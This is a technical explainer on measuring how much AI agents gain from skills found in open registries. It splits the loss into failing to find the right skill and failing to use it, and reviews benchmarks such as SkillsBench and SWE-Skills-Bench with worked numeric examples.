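# Separating skill discovery from skill use when AI agents search open registries

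## Agent skills, open registries and what a single score hides

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files or look things up. An agent skill is a folder of instructions for an agent. Every skill has a text file named SKILL.md that explains how to do one kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms or drafting release notes, and some also have scripts and data. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, shows it the skills and manages its context, which is the text the model has in view at any moment.

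The AI company Anthropic introduced skills in this form for its Claude models on 16 October 2025, in the post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. According to a later update to the post, the company published the format as an open standard on 18 December. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the standard's home page already listed GitHub, VS Code and Cursor as adopters, and that OpenAI's Codex had joined them by 20 December.

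Public catalogues, called registries, now hold millions of skills. An agent with access to one can search for a skill that someone else wrote, load its instructions and follow them. If the agent then does better than it did alone, the improvement may come from the instructions or from how well the agent found them, chose them over the alternatives and followed them, and you can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

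*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tools. A tool gives an agent an operation, such as a web search. A skill supplies the know-how to decide when to use that operation, handle failures and check the result.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Here is a made-up skill for turning a sales workbook into a chart:

```
---
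name: monthly-sales-chart
description: Totals the sales records in an Excel workbook by month
  and draws a bar chart. Use for sales reports or charts of
  spreadsheet data.
---
# Monthly sales chart

1. Find the date and amount columns.
2. Treat blank or non-numeric amounts as missing, and report how many.
3. Run scripts/monthly_totals.py on the cleaned table.
4. Save the chart as a PNG and check that the labels are readable.
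```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only two fields in a skill file's frontmatter: a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Below the frontmatter, the skill's author can write whatever helps, in any format.

The agent reads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text before the user's request. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). If the model matches a task to a description, it reads the whole SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens. It opens other files or runs scripts only when the task requires them.

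Anthropic illustrates this with a PDF skill. At the start, Claude sees only the skill's name and description and the user's message. It runs a shell command to read the skill's SKILL.md, which refers to a second file, forms.md. Claude opens that too because the user wants a form filled in. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF form. Claude can run it without reading either the script or the PDF into its context.

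When a model chooses a skill, it has only the description to go on. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, contrasts "Handles releases", which gives a model nothing to match a request against, with a longer description that names the operations and when to use them. The choice is also probabilistic, and a skill that fails to load when it should leaves no trace, whereas a programmer who calls a function wrongly often gets a compiler error. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@skills*, report that skill authors respond by padding descriptions with trigger conditions, which take up about 150 words in the flagship skill of the payments company Stripe.

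Yin and colleagues also argue that one agent can hold fewer than a hundred skills if they are to load reliably without a prompt from the user. This figure is a rough guess, since they are promoting their own delivery protocol and infer the number largely from other research on how models handle long prompts. Whatever the exact limit, an agent can't be shown every skill. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions of 85,000 skills come to 8.5 million tokens, so something has to cut the pool down to a short list before the agent starts work.

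### Registries and their sizes

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) defines a skill registry as a public catalogue where authors publish skills and users discover them. Its example is ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. According to the registry's documentation (OpenClaw, *ClawHub*), one command searches the registry and another installs a skill from it. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload a skill. ClawHub runs automated checks on published skills, but harmful skills do get into registries. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major marketplace.

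Other registries gather skills differently. Skills Marketplace, or SkillsMP, collects them from public GitHub repositories that have at least two stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), according to its FAQ. The web company Vercel runs skills.sh, which indexes the public skills that people install through an open command-line program and ranks them by number of installs. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months*, an October 2026 article from the API catalogue APIs.io, cites Vercel's own figures, in which the top 375 skills account for 62% of installs and nearly half of all skills have exactly one install.

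The table below shows earlier counts from 2026 alongside the latest. The November figures come from *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the May figures from Zhou and colleagues, and the exact counts for ClawHub from Xiong and Zhang. The figure of a million for skills.sh comes from Vercel.

| Registry | Earlier counts | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | over 700,000 (May) | over 4 million files (November) |
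| SkillNet | over 300,000 (May) | over 500,000 (November) |
| ClawHub | 33,399 (20 March), 65,175 (22 June), 68,096 (14 July) | over 85,000 (November) |
| skills.sh | over 90,000 (May) | 1 million (reported in October) |

These are counts of listings or files, and the number of different skills is much smaller. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Of these, 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. SkillsMP draws on the same repositories, so its 4 million files probably include many copies.

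Skill totals also depend on what counts as a listing. Yin and colleagues' July crawl found only 56,804 skills, in 1,133 repositories that skills.sh and similar registries index. Vercel's figure is a million, so the two counts probably cover different things.

### One task, three stages

Chen and colleagues worked through a single request on ClawHub that illustrates what can go wrong. A user wants a Python script that reads sales records from an Excel workbook, totals them by month and draws a bar chart, along with instructions for running it. The workbook has 32 rows, three of them with a blank or non-numeric amount. The chart needs readable Chinese labels.

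The first step, discovery, is getting the right skill into the short list of candidates the agent sees. When Chen and colleagues submitted the whole request as one query, ClawHub returned nothing, because its search finds only skills whose text exactly matches the words of the query. Splitting the request into eight keyword queries produced relevant candidates, although "read excel" returned spreadsheet skills without charting features.

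(The word "discovery" has other uses in this literature. The home page of Agent Skills applies it to the loading of names and descriptions at startup, and Jiang and colleagues apply it to noticing that some recurring job deserves a skill in the first place.)

The next step is selection, in which the agent decides whether to load a skill and which one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to search ClawHub and recommend skills. Over three runs it recommended 11 different skills. In one run it recommended five whose functions overlapped heavily. It also recommended Anthropic's own xlsx skill, whose text explicitly excludes jobs where the user wants a standalone Python script. An agent that loads that skill has chosen a distractor, a candidate that isn't the right one for the task. The opposite mistake is to load nothing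 when the right skill is in the list.

Application is carrying out the task with the skill loaded, including adapting the skill when it fits only in part. The selection method that Chen and colleagues propose chose three skills for this task. One of them, xlsx-zh, includes a check that Excel formulas recalculate correctly, but the task needed a check that the script runs and produces the chart. An agent that performs the check as written could hand over a script it has never run. A better agent would work out what the check was for and test the script. Destefanis points out that an agent may also load a skill and then ignore it.

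This example covers only one request, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the finished work succeeded, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. It does show that each stage depends on the one before it, since an agent can't select a skill that never reached its list or apply one that it never loaded. The task may still succeed when the search fails completely, because many models can write a bar-chart script without a skill.

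### Who runs the search

In some set-ups, the agent runs the search. The model writes a query, reads the results, rewords the query if the results look poor, and decides when to stop. Discovery then depends partly on the model, since a model that breaks a request into sensible keywords will find skills that another model misses.

In other set-ups, the harness searches for skills using the text of the task, and the model never writes a query. The harness then gives the model the names and descriptions of the top few results. Two models working in the same harness on the same tasks get identical short lists, so any difference between their scores must come from how they select and apply skills, or from what they can do without them. A harness that passed the whole sales-chart request to ClawHub's search would have got nothing back, however good the model was.

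People call both arrangements "registry access". Before reading anything into a score, it is worth checking which one produced it.

### Two measures, and two agents with the same score

The usual measure of success is the pass rate. This is the average score on a benchmark's automatic checks, normally the share of attempts that pass. If an agent tries ten tasks three times each and 18 of the 30 attempts pass, its pass rate is 60%. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even when nothing has changed, so Destefanis judges a skill over several runs.

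Recall at k measures the search by the share of right skills that appear among the first k results. A skill is "right" if the benchmark lists it as meant for the task. Suppose each of the ten tasks has one right skill, and the search ranks it first for four tasks, second to fifth for three, and lower or nowhere for the other three. Recall at 1 is then 40%, and recall at 5 is 70%. Lengthening the list can only raise recall, but it gives the agent more distractors to choose among.

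Recall also depends on how matches are scored. If a registry holds an exact copy of the right skill under another name, a strict scorer counts the copy as a miss, even though the agent would read the same instructions. Many SKILL.md files are copies, so this will happen often unless duplicates are removed first.

Now take two imaginary agents, A and B, which each attempt 100 tasks once with access to the same registry. Both pass 60.

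| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the search returned the right skill | 40 | 90 |
| Passes on those tasks | 36 | 54 |
| Passes on the other tasks | 24 of 60 | 6 of 10 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% |

Agent A searches badly. On most tasks, 60 in all, it finds only poor matches, yet it passes 24 of these by adapting what it found or managing without. When it does get the right skill, it nearly always succeeds. Agent B finds the right skill nine times out of ten, but it passes 60% of tasks whether or not it has the right skill. A better search engine might help A a lot but would do very little for B, which needs to get better at choosing skills or following them.

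A's 90% on the 40 tasks where its search succeeded is an unreliable guide to how it would do on the other 60 with the right skill, because those tasks may be harder or easier. Finding out requires giving A the right skill for those 60 tasks and running them again.

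## How a gain is split between the skill and the agent's search

To split agent A's gain between the skills and its search, an experimenter has to run the same tasks several times, changing only the help the agent gets.

### Three runs on the same tasks

The minimal design has three runs. In the no-skill run, the agent attempts each task alone. In the handed-skill run, which papers usually call the oracle condition, the experimenter gives the agent the right skill. In the search run, the right skill is in a large pool, and the agent, or a search system acting for it, has to find it. The model, harness, tasks and automatic checks stay the same in all three runs.

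Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, built a benchmark on this plan. They wrote 636 skills for 5,400 problems, which range from applying theorems to medical calculations and programming, and mixed those skills into a pool of 25,626 others from the web. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta, solved 47.8% of the problems with no skill and 64.4% when given the right skill. In one version of the search run, a keyword search called BM25 picked 50 candidates and the model chose one from their names and descriptions, which led it to solve 59.2%. Giving the model the right skill therefore raised its score by 16.6 points, and making it search reduced that gain by 5.2 points.

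For each task, let N, H and S be the agent's success rates in the no-skill, handed-skill and search runs. Each rate is 0 or 1 if the agent attempts the task once, and can be a fraction if it makes several attempts. Averaged over the tasks, H − N is the agent's gain from being handed the right skills, S − N is its gain from having access to the pool, and H − S is what it loses by having to search.

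### Discovery loss and use loss

An agent can lose ground in the search run because the right skill never reached its short list, or because it had the skill in the list and made poor use of it. To separate these, the experimenter needs one more record from each search run. Let R be 1 if the search returned the right skill and 0 if it didn't. R and 1 − R always add up to 1, so multiplying H − S by their sum changes nothing:

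H − S = (1 − R)(H − S) + R(H − S)

Averaging both sides over all the tasks gives

mean(H − S) = mean[(1 − R)(H − S)] + mean[R(H − S)]

Each task's H − S counts toward only one of the two terms on the right. It counts toward the discovery loss, mean[(1 − R)(H − S)], if the search missed the right skill, and toward the use loss, mean[R(H − S)], if the search returned it.

Here is an invented example with 100 tasks and one attempt per task in each run:

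| | Search returned the right skill | Search missed it | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Solved with no skill | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Solved with the right skill handed over | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Solved by searching | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| Lost by searching | 5 | 13 | 18 |

With the right skills, the agent solves 60 tasks instead of 30. When it has to search for them, it solves only 42. Of the 18 tasks lost, 13 are discovery loss and 5 are use loss.

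The use loss still combines selection and application errors. An agent that ignored the right skill and one that loaded it but applied it badly look the same in the table, so the experimenter also has to log which skills the agent loaded.

A difference of five tasks out of 50 is also small. Suppose that, when it had to search, the agent failed seven tasks it had solved when given the skill, and solved two it had failed. If searching made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. More tasks, or more attempts at each one, would give a more precise estimate. Either loss can also be negative, because an agent sometimes does better with what it finds than with what the experimenter would have given it.

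When a task has several right skills, calculating R requires a rule for what counts as a successful search. When Su and colleagues sort their problems by whether the search succeeded, they count a search as successful if at least one right skill is among the candidates. If they required all the right skills, more tasks would count as misses, and some of the use loss would become discovery loss without any change in the agent's behaviour.

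### Comparing hits with misses

The search run alone may not be a reliable substitute for the extra runs. In the example, the agent solved 28 of the 50 tasks (56%) where the search returned the right skill and 14 of the 50 (28%) where it missed. From this comparison, finding the right skill seems to raise the solve rate by 28 percentage points.

Searching raised the agent's success rate on the hit tasks by 22 points, from 17 of 50 tasks solved with no skill to 28 of 50. The gap between hit and missed tasks after searching was larger, at 28 points, mostly because the hit tasks were easier for the agent to begin with. With no skill, it solved 34% of the hit tasks and 26% of the missed ones, which adds 8 points to the gap. Searching also raised its success rate on the missed tasks by 2 points, which brings the gap down to 28 (22 + 8 − 2).

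Searches may well succeed more often on easy tasks. A request in standard vocabulary is easier to match to a skill's description, and the model has probably seen more like it in training. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, for instance if an agent searches only when it is stuck. It can even reverse the sign of the measured effect. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite did 6.2 points better on programming tasks where it had retrieved a skill than on tasks where it hadn't. But on the tasks where it had retrieved one, it did 15.6 points worse than it did on the same tasks with skills switched off.

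### Why recall doesn't predict the gain

Another shortcut is to multiply recall by the agent's gain when it is handed the right skill. If that gain is 30 points and the search returns the skill half the time, the estimate is 15 points, but the agent in the example gains 12.

The shortcut treats every hit as worth the full handed-skill gain and every miss as worth nothing. The exact sum is

gain = handed-skill gain on the hits − use loss + gain on the misses

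with each term counted over all the tasks. In the example this is 16 − 5 + 1 = 12. (The first term is 16 and not 15 because the right skills happen to help slightly more on the hit tasks.)

The error can be much larger in practice. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that comes with skills for each task. Having the right skills raised its pass rate by 15.8 points. When it had to search about 34,000 skills, its recall at 5 was 65.5%. The shortcut therefore predicts a gain of 10.3 points, but the actual gain was 4.7 points.

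Some factors that the shortcut leaves out raise the gain. An agent whose search misses the right skill may still find another that does the job. The evidence for this covers tools more than skills, and mostly APIs, which programs use to call services such as weather forecasts. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) tests tool search over 46,984 APIs and treats search quality as a ceiling on how many tasks the agent can complete, because the model almost always picked from the tools the search returned. That ceiling follows only if no other tool could do the job.

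Often a different tool would also work. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, had language models look for equivalents to the tools that a benchmark lists as correct, and found at least one alternative combination for 75.2% of 7,360 queries. In a benchmark with 17,810 skills, the same method found an average of 10.8 valid combinations per query. Counting these as correct raised the recall at 10 of a BM25 search from 49.4% to 62.6%, with no change in the search results. The models judged equivalence by reading documentation, without running the tools, so some of the equivalents probably don't work, but many do. On 568 tasks from the tool-use benchmark ToolBench, agents with the equivalent tools had pass rates 3.5 to 6.5 points higher than agents with the listed ones.

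When Liu and colleagues removed the right skills from the pool, Kimi K2.5 scored 2.0 points lower than it did with no skills at all, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 0.8 points lower. Differences this small could be noise. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the models spending effort on unhelpful instructions, which seems plausible.

The agent may also leave a good skill unused. Su and colleagues looked at problems that GPT-5.4 had failed without a skill and for which the right skill was among the 50 candidates. GPT-5.4 loaded a skill on only 40.2% of them. In the SkillsBench experiments of *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents often opened several skills but didn't reliably stick with the right one. Both failures add to the use loss, and recall doesn't measure either.

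### The order in which help is removed

Suppose the developer of the agent in the example installs a perfect search engine, so that the right skill is in the short list for all 100 tasks. The discovery loss was 13 tasks, but the agent will recover all 13 only if it uses each newly found skill as well as it would if given that skill directly. On the first 50 tasks, it solved 5 fewer than it would have if given the skills directly. If it also falls 5 short on the other 50, it will solve 22 of them instead of 27. The agent then recovers 8 of the 13 tasks, and the use loss grows from 5 to 10.

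Now suppose the developer first trains the agent to use found skills perfectly. This recovers 5 tasks, and a perfect search engine would then recover the other 13. The same 18 lost tasks therefore split into 8 for discovery and 10 for use, or 13 for discovery and 5 for use, depending on what the developer fixes first. Both splits are valid, and they differ because better search recovers more tasks when the agent makes good use of what it finds.

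The loss formula always gives 13 and 5 because it compares each missed task with a run in which the agent is handed the skill. Measuring the other split takes an extra run, in which the experimenter puts the right skill into every short list along with some distractors. Both Su and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did this. In the example, this run would score 50, 8 above the search run and 10 below the handed-skill run.

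The same problem comes up when experimenters ask how much the quality of the skills matters. Many real tasks have no skill written for them, and the agent has to make do with general-purpose ones. An experiment can then vary both the quality of the skill and who does the finding, which makes four cells. These numbers are again invented, and continue the example:

| Tasks solved out of 100 | Experimenter hands the skill over | Agent has to search |
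|---|---|---|
| The right skill exists | 60 | 42 |
| Only general-purpose skills exist | 40 | 36 |

The agent loses 24 tasks between the top left and the bottom right, but how that loss splits between searching and poorer skills depends on which change the experimenter makes first. If the experimenter first makes the agent search and then removes the right skills from the pool, the score goes from 60 to 42 to 36, so searching seems to account for 18 of the lost tasks and poorer skills for only 6. If the experimenter first swaps the right skill for the best general-purpose one and then makes the agent search, the score goes from 60 to 40 to 36, and poorer skills account for 20 and searching for 4.

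Liu and colleagues removed help in one fixed order, and their runs fill three of the four cells. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell 11.1 points when it had to search for skills, and another 1.7 when the right skills were removed from the pool. These results don't establish that search matters far more than skill quality, because the split may depend on the order of the steps. The researchers didn't test the bottom-left cell, in which the agent is handed the best general-purpose skill for each task. If Claude passed 40% of tasks there, taking the steps in the other order would attribute 11.2 points to skill quality and 1.6 to search.

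To fill that cell, an experimenter has to decide which general-purpose skill is best for each task. They could try several candidates and keep the one with the highest pass rate. They would then need to test that skill on a fresh set of attempts, because the highest pass rate in a noisy comparison is usually partly due to luck.

With all four cells filled, one way to set the shares is to average over the orders. Searching accounts for a loss of 18 tasks in one order and 4 in the other, an average of 11. Poorer skills account for 6 and 20, an average of 13. The averages add up to the full 24, and the shares don't depend on which factor is counted first. Game theorists call this the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among players. The amount of work grows quickly with the number of factors, as three factors need eight cells and have six orders.

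The four numbers in the table are more useful than the average to someone with a particular decision to make. For example, a developer who can improve the search engine but can't change what is in the registry needs to know how much improving search would help with the registry as it is.

### What the split takes for granted

The formula assumes that each task has one right skill or a known set of them. If the search returns an equivalent skill outside that set, R is 0. If the agent then fails to load it, the formula records a discovery loss, even though the search found a suitable skill. Public registries contain so many copies that this will inflate the discovery loss unless someone removes the copies or adds the equivalents to the set. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting scores both ways. For some tasks, a registry may hold no right skill, and the experimenter has to write one for the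 handed-skill run. H − S then includes the loss from the missing skill, which no search engine could fix.

The right skill also mustn't give away the answer. Liu and colleagues describe a SkillsBench task in which the agent must find the days when certain river and coastal stations flooded. Its three skills name the API to call, give the address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting flood days, which is close to a complete solution. Skills like these raise H well above what a reusable skill could achieve. Since the agent gets no such help when its search misses, most of the exaggeration is counted as discovery loss. To prevent this in their own skills, Su and colleagues replaced examples that overlapped with the test problems and removed benchmark-specific constants, so that the agent still has to work out which case applies and carry out the procedure.

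Finally, the harness has to be the same in every run. Llama-3.3-70B scored 59.2% in the search run with a harness that made it pick one skill from the list. Su and colleagues also tried a harness that showed the model the same 50 candidates but let it decide whether to load any. Its score fell to 48.5%, barely above the 47.8% it scored with no skills. The search can't explain this drop, because the candidates were the same. In the handed-skill run, the harness put the full text of the right skill into the prompt, so a use loss measured against that run includes whatever the model loses by having to load skills itself.

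Papers also differ in how they give the agent a skill. In their main version, Liu and colleagues put the right skills in the agent's folder and let the agent choose whether to load them. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of tasks that way, and 55.4% when they told it to load them all. Using the lower figure as H leaves out the 4.2 points lost when the agent chooses what to load. Losses are harder to compare between models, because Liu and colleagues ran each model in its own harness. Kimi K2.5 loaded skills more often than Claude did, and the cause could be the model or the harness.

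### The same comparison in tool-use research

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) made much the same comparison for tools. It scored models separately on calling APIs they had been given, on searching for an API and then calling it, and on planning a series of searches and calls. GPT-4 got 63.66%, 37.04% and 70.00% of its calls right. Each score comes from a different set of dialogues, so the differences between them don't measure how much accuracy is lost when a model has to search or plan. GPT-4 even scored highest on the task that required the most of it. The error analysis is more informative, because it shows that failed searches made up 68% of GPT-4's errors.

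*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same tasks throughout, asking models to write calls to machine-learning APIs with no documentation, with the top search result, or with the right document. On APIs from the model library Hugging Face, GPT-4 scored 19.80% with no documentation and 85.07% with the right document. With a BM25 search it scored 16.48%, lower than with no documentation, and with a better search system it scored 44.58%. The 85.07% is less impressive than it looks because, for these APIs, the scoring only checked whether GPT-4 named the right domain, such as image classification. The document states the domain, so GPT-4 could have copied it.

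In *ToolLLM*, by Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), their model ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of tasks with the listed APIs and 67.3% with the top five results from a search system they had trained. Qin and colleagues credit the slightly higher pass rate to the search finding similar APIs that worked better than the listed ones. The effect varied considerably between task sets. Search raised the pass rate by 7 points on one set of single-tool tasks and lowered it by 8.5 points on one set of tasks that needed several tools.

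Later work repeated the comparison and got different results. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 lost 11.4 points on single-tool ToolBench tasks when tools found by a general-purpose search model replaced the listed ones. *ToolOmni* (2026) reports that its model beat GPT-3.5 by only 1.7 points when both had the listed tools and by much more when both had to search, so most of its advantage comes from finding tools.

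Discovery loss depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026) found that off-the-shelf search systems put the right tool among the first 20 results for 97% to 98% of queries on StableToolBench, but did much worse on another benchmark, ToolRet. An agent that gets 20 results per query on StableToolBench can therefore have almost no discovery loss, even if it would search poorly on other benchmarks.

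## Experiments that hand the agent the right skill

Discovery loss and use loss are both measured against the handed-skill run, so it matters what that run's score is made of.

### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark that several later skill experiments reuse. Volunteers from universities and companies contributed the tasks, and each task came with skills for doing it. In one task, the agent gets population and income data and must produce an Excel workbook with pivot tables. Without a skill, agents usually loaded the data correctly but failed to create the pivot tables. The skill explains how to create them with openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files.

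Each task runs in a container, an isolated computing environment with the data files inside. When the agent finishes, a test script checks its output, for instance by confirming that a file exists or that a number falls within a tolerance. A run passes only if it passes every check. No language model grades the output. Li and colleagues accepted a task only if a reference solution passed all the checks.

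The first version, from February 2026, had three conditions. In the two usual ones, the agent got either no skills or a folder of skills that the task text never mentioned. In the third, it got no skills, but a prompt told it to begin by writing down the procedures it would need. Li and colleagues tested seven pairings of model and harness: Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI, and GPT-5.2 in Codex. This gave 7,308 valid runs.

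The right skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points. Every pairing improved, with gains ranging from 13.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 23.3 for Opus 4.5.

Papers that cite SkillsBench give different task counts, partly because the benchmark has changed. Li and colleagues accepted 86 tasks for the February version and scored 84 of them. According to the June announcement of version 1.1, which onusoz (2026) reposted, the makers then rechecked every task, added new ones and moved tasks with external dependencies into a separate set. The newest version of the paper has 87 tasks.

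| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scored | 84 | 87 |
| Pairings of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| No-skill pass rate | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Handed-skill pass rate | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain, before rounding | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Tasks that got worse with skills | 16 | 13 |

The average gain barely changed, although the June models are newer and start from a higher baseline. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 46.8% of tasks without skills and gained 19.7 points with them. Gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. Newer models have since replaced many of these models. The evaluation company Vals AI runs the same comparison on its own leaderboard, which has at least 36 entries.

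In the February version, software engineering gained the least, at 4.5 points, and healthcare the most, at 51.9. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because training data contains plenty of code but much less about tasks such as harmonising clinical data. That is plausible, but *SkillsBench Review*, a critique on the Evaluating Evals Substack, points out that the healthcare figure rests on only two tasks.

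Agents did worse on some tasks when given skills. In February the largest fall was 39.3 points, on a task about merging taxonomies. In June, Li and colleagues examined nine tasks where scores fell and found skills steering agents towards heavy optimisation methods where simpler ones would do, or towards software they couldn't debug. These explanations may be right, but the falls on these nine tasks are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest fall, 7.4 points, is a difference of four runs.

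Tasks that came with one skill gained 18.0 points in the June version, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues take this to mean that too many skills overload the agent. But the groups contain different tasks, and tasks that need four or more skills may be harder to help with. Varying the number of skills on the same task would distinguish the two explanations.

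An agent can also have the right skill in its folder and never open it. In the June runs, GPT-5.5 in Codex opened at least one of the task's skills 99% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 46% of the time. The rate also depended heavily on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of its runs in Gemini CLI but 54% in the open-source harness OpenHands. Skills raised its pass rate by 24.8 points in Gemini CLI and 19.0 in OpenHands. In the OpenHands runs where it opened no skill, its pass rate works out to about 34%, almost exactly its rate when given no skills. SkillsBench's handed-skill run therefore removes the search and the distractors, but the agent still has to decide whether to load a skill.

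### Public skills on software tasks

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that decision too in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They chose 98 public skills from a marketplace's leaderboards and paired each with a real GitHub repository. A prompted model used each skill's text to write ten programming tasks that the skill should help with, along with tests for them. In the run where the agent was given the skill, a command at the start of the prompt loaded the whole skill, so the agent couldn't overlook it.

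Each job ran once with the skill and once without it, in four pairings of model and coding tool: GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6 in Codex, and Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the agent's work passed 76.6% of checks without the skill and 76.9% with it.

For each skill, Han and colleagues tested whether results on its ten jobs shifted in one direction more consistently than chance would explain. Four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect. Ten jobs is a small sample, so the test may have missed real effects among the 92. The six significant results are also weak evidence, since at the usual 5% threshold up to about five of 98 skills with no effect would look significant by chance.

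Two of the six are hard to attribute to chance. The skill viper-configuration raised the score by 17.7 points and helped in all four pairings. It directs the agent to Viper, a library for handling settings in the Go programming language. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of the 40 without it. Without the skill, they often wrote their own code to load settings and failed the checks. The skill asyncio-patterns lowered the score by 17.0 points and hurt in all four pairings.

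A relevant skill can hurt performance by being too specific. In one task, the agent had to add four workflow files to a folder called ci/. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this and passed all 16 checks. When given a skill whose template had nearly the right content but used a different folder, it put the files in the template's folder and failed 14 of the checks.

A skill's benefit also depends on what the agent already does without it. A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41.3 points, mostly because it led the model to install the project's dependencies and run the tests. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini did this in only four of ten jobs, while the other three pairings did it in nine or ten. The skill had no reliable effect on those three.

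Skills added 16 points in SkillsBench and almost nothing in Han and colleagues' benchmark. Software was already the weakest domain in SkillsBench, and Han and colleagues' agents started from a much higher baseline, but I think task selection explains more of the gap. SkillsBench's reviewers reject any task that agents can solve without procedural guidance, and they require tasks to be significantly easier with the skills. Its average is therefore the gain on tasks where people already had reason to expect one. Han and colleagues instead started from popular skills and measured whatever effect they had.

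### Skills that agents write for themselves

In SkillsBench's third condition, agents wrote their own procedures, which did not help overall. Across the five pairings that Li and colleagues tested this way in February, the pass rate was 1.3 points lower than in the no-skill run. Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points, while GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. The procedures were often too vague, for example recommending the data library pandas without naming the functions to use.

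In the June version, one session writes skills for the task but is told not to solve it, and a fresh session then attempts the task with those skills. Opus 4.7 scored 8.1 points lower with these skills than with no skills, GPT-5.5 scored 11.3 lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11.5 lower.

Li and colleagues' audit of a few of these runs makes it doubtful that bad writing is the whole explanation. In 10 of 12 audited runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An unopened skill can't help, but it shouldn't cost 11 points either, so something else in the set-up may have lowered the scores. In one Claude task, writing the skill used up the run before the solving session had produced anything. In another task, the self-written skill insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (Li and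 colleagues later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading too.)

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by letting the agent do research first. The system reads the task, searches documentation, code repositories and the web, and drafts up to four skills. It writes its own tests from facts it has looked up, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, and revises the skills up to three times if they fail those tests. It has no access to the benchmark's tests, and a filter keeps the benchmark's name out of its searches.

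Opus 4.6 passed 43.6% of SkillsBench tasks with these skills, 25.5% with none, and 44.5% with the human-written ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 42.1%, 25.0%, and 44.8%. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% without skills when Li and colleagues ran it in the same harness in February. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports that skills refined through repeated checking beat the human-written ones on SkillsBench by a wide margin.

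So models can write useful skills if they can look things up and test their drafts, but not in a single draft from memory. However, OpenSkill builds each skill for a specific task it can already see, and puts in extra effort that the no-skill agent doesn't get. Its success shows that an agent can match a hand-picked skill without a registry, but is weaker evidence that it could write skills that help with other people's jobs.

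### Why a handed skill helps

A skill adds text to the agent's context, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from extra text of any kind. *Demystifying Agent Skills* tests this by giving agents the same experience in two forms. The researchers collected successful and failed attempts at each task and cleaned up some of them into a "workflow memory", a record of what the agent did, which they added to the prompt. They also had a model condense the same attempts into a skill, which they put in a folder for the agent to open.

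They then compared 528 matched sets of three runs, with all three runs in a set on the same task. Agents passed 59.1% with no help, 55.9% with the workflow memory and 61.9% with the skill. The skill's 6.1-point lead over the workflow memory is barely statistically significant (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4 points), and its 2.8-point lead over no help is not significant (95% interval −2.3 to 8.0).

That small lead averages results from skills made from very different material. On command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 59.4% with no help. It passed 75.5% with skills made from five successful attempts and 51.6% with skills made from five failed ones.

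The researchers also tried two simpler kinds of help on 26 of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI with five attempts per task:

| Help given | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Short plan, written from the task text | 47.7% |
| Checklist of tests, drawn from earlier attempts | 59.2% |
| Workflow memory | 62.3% |
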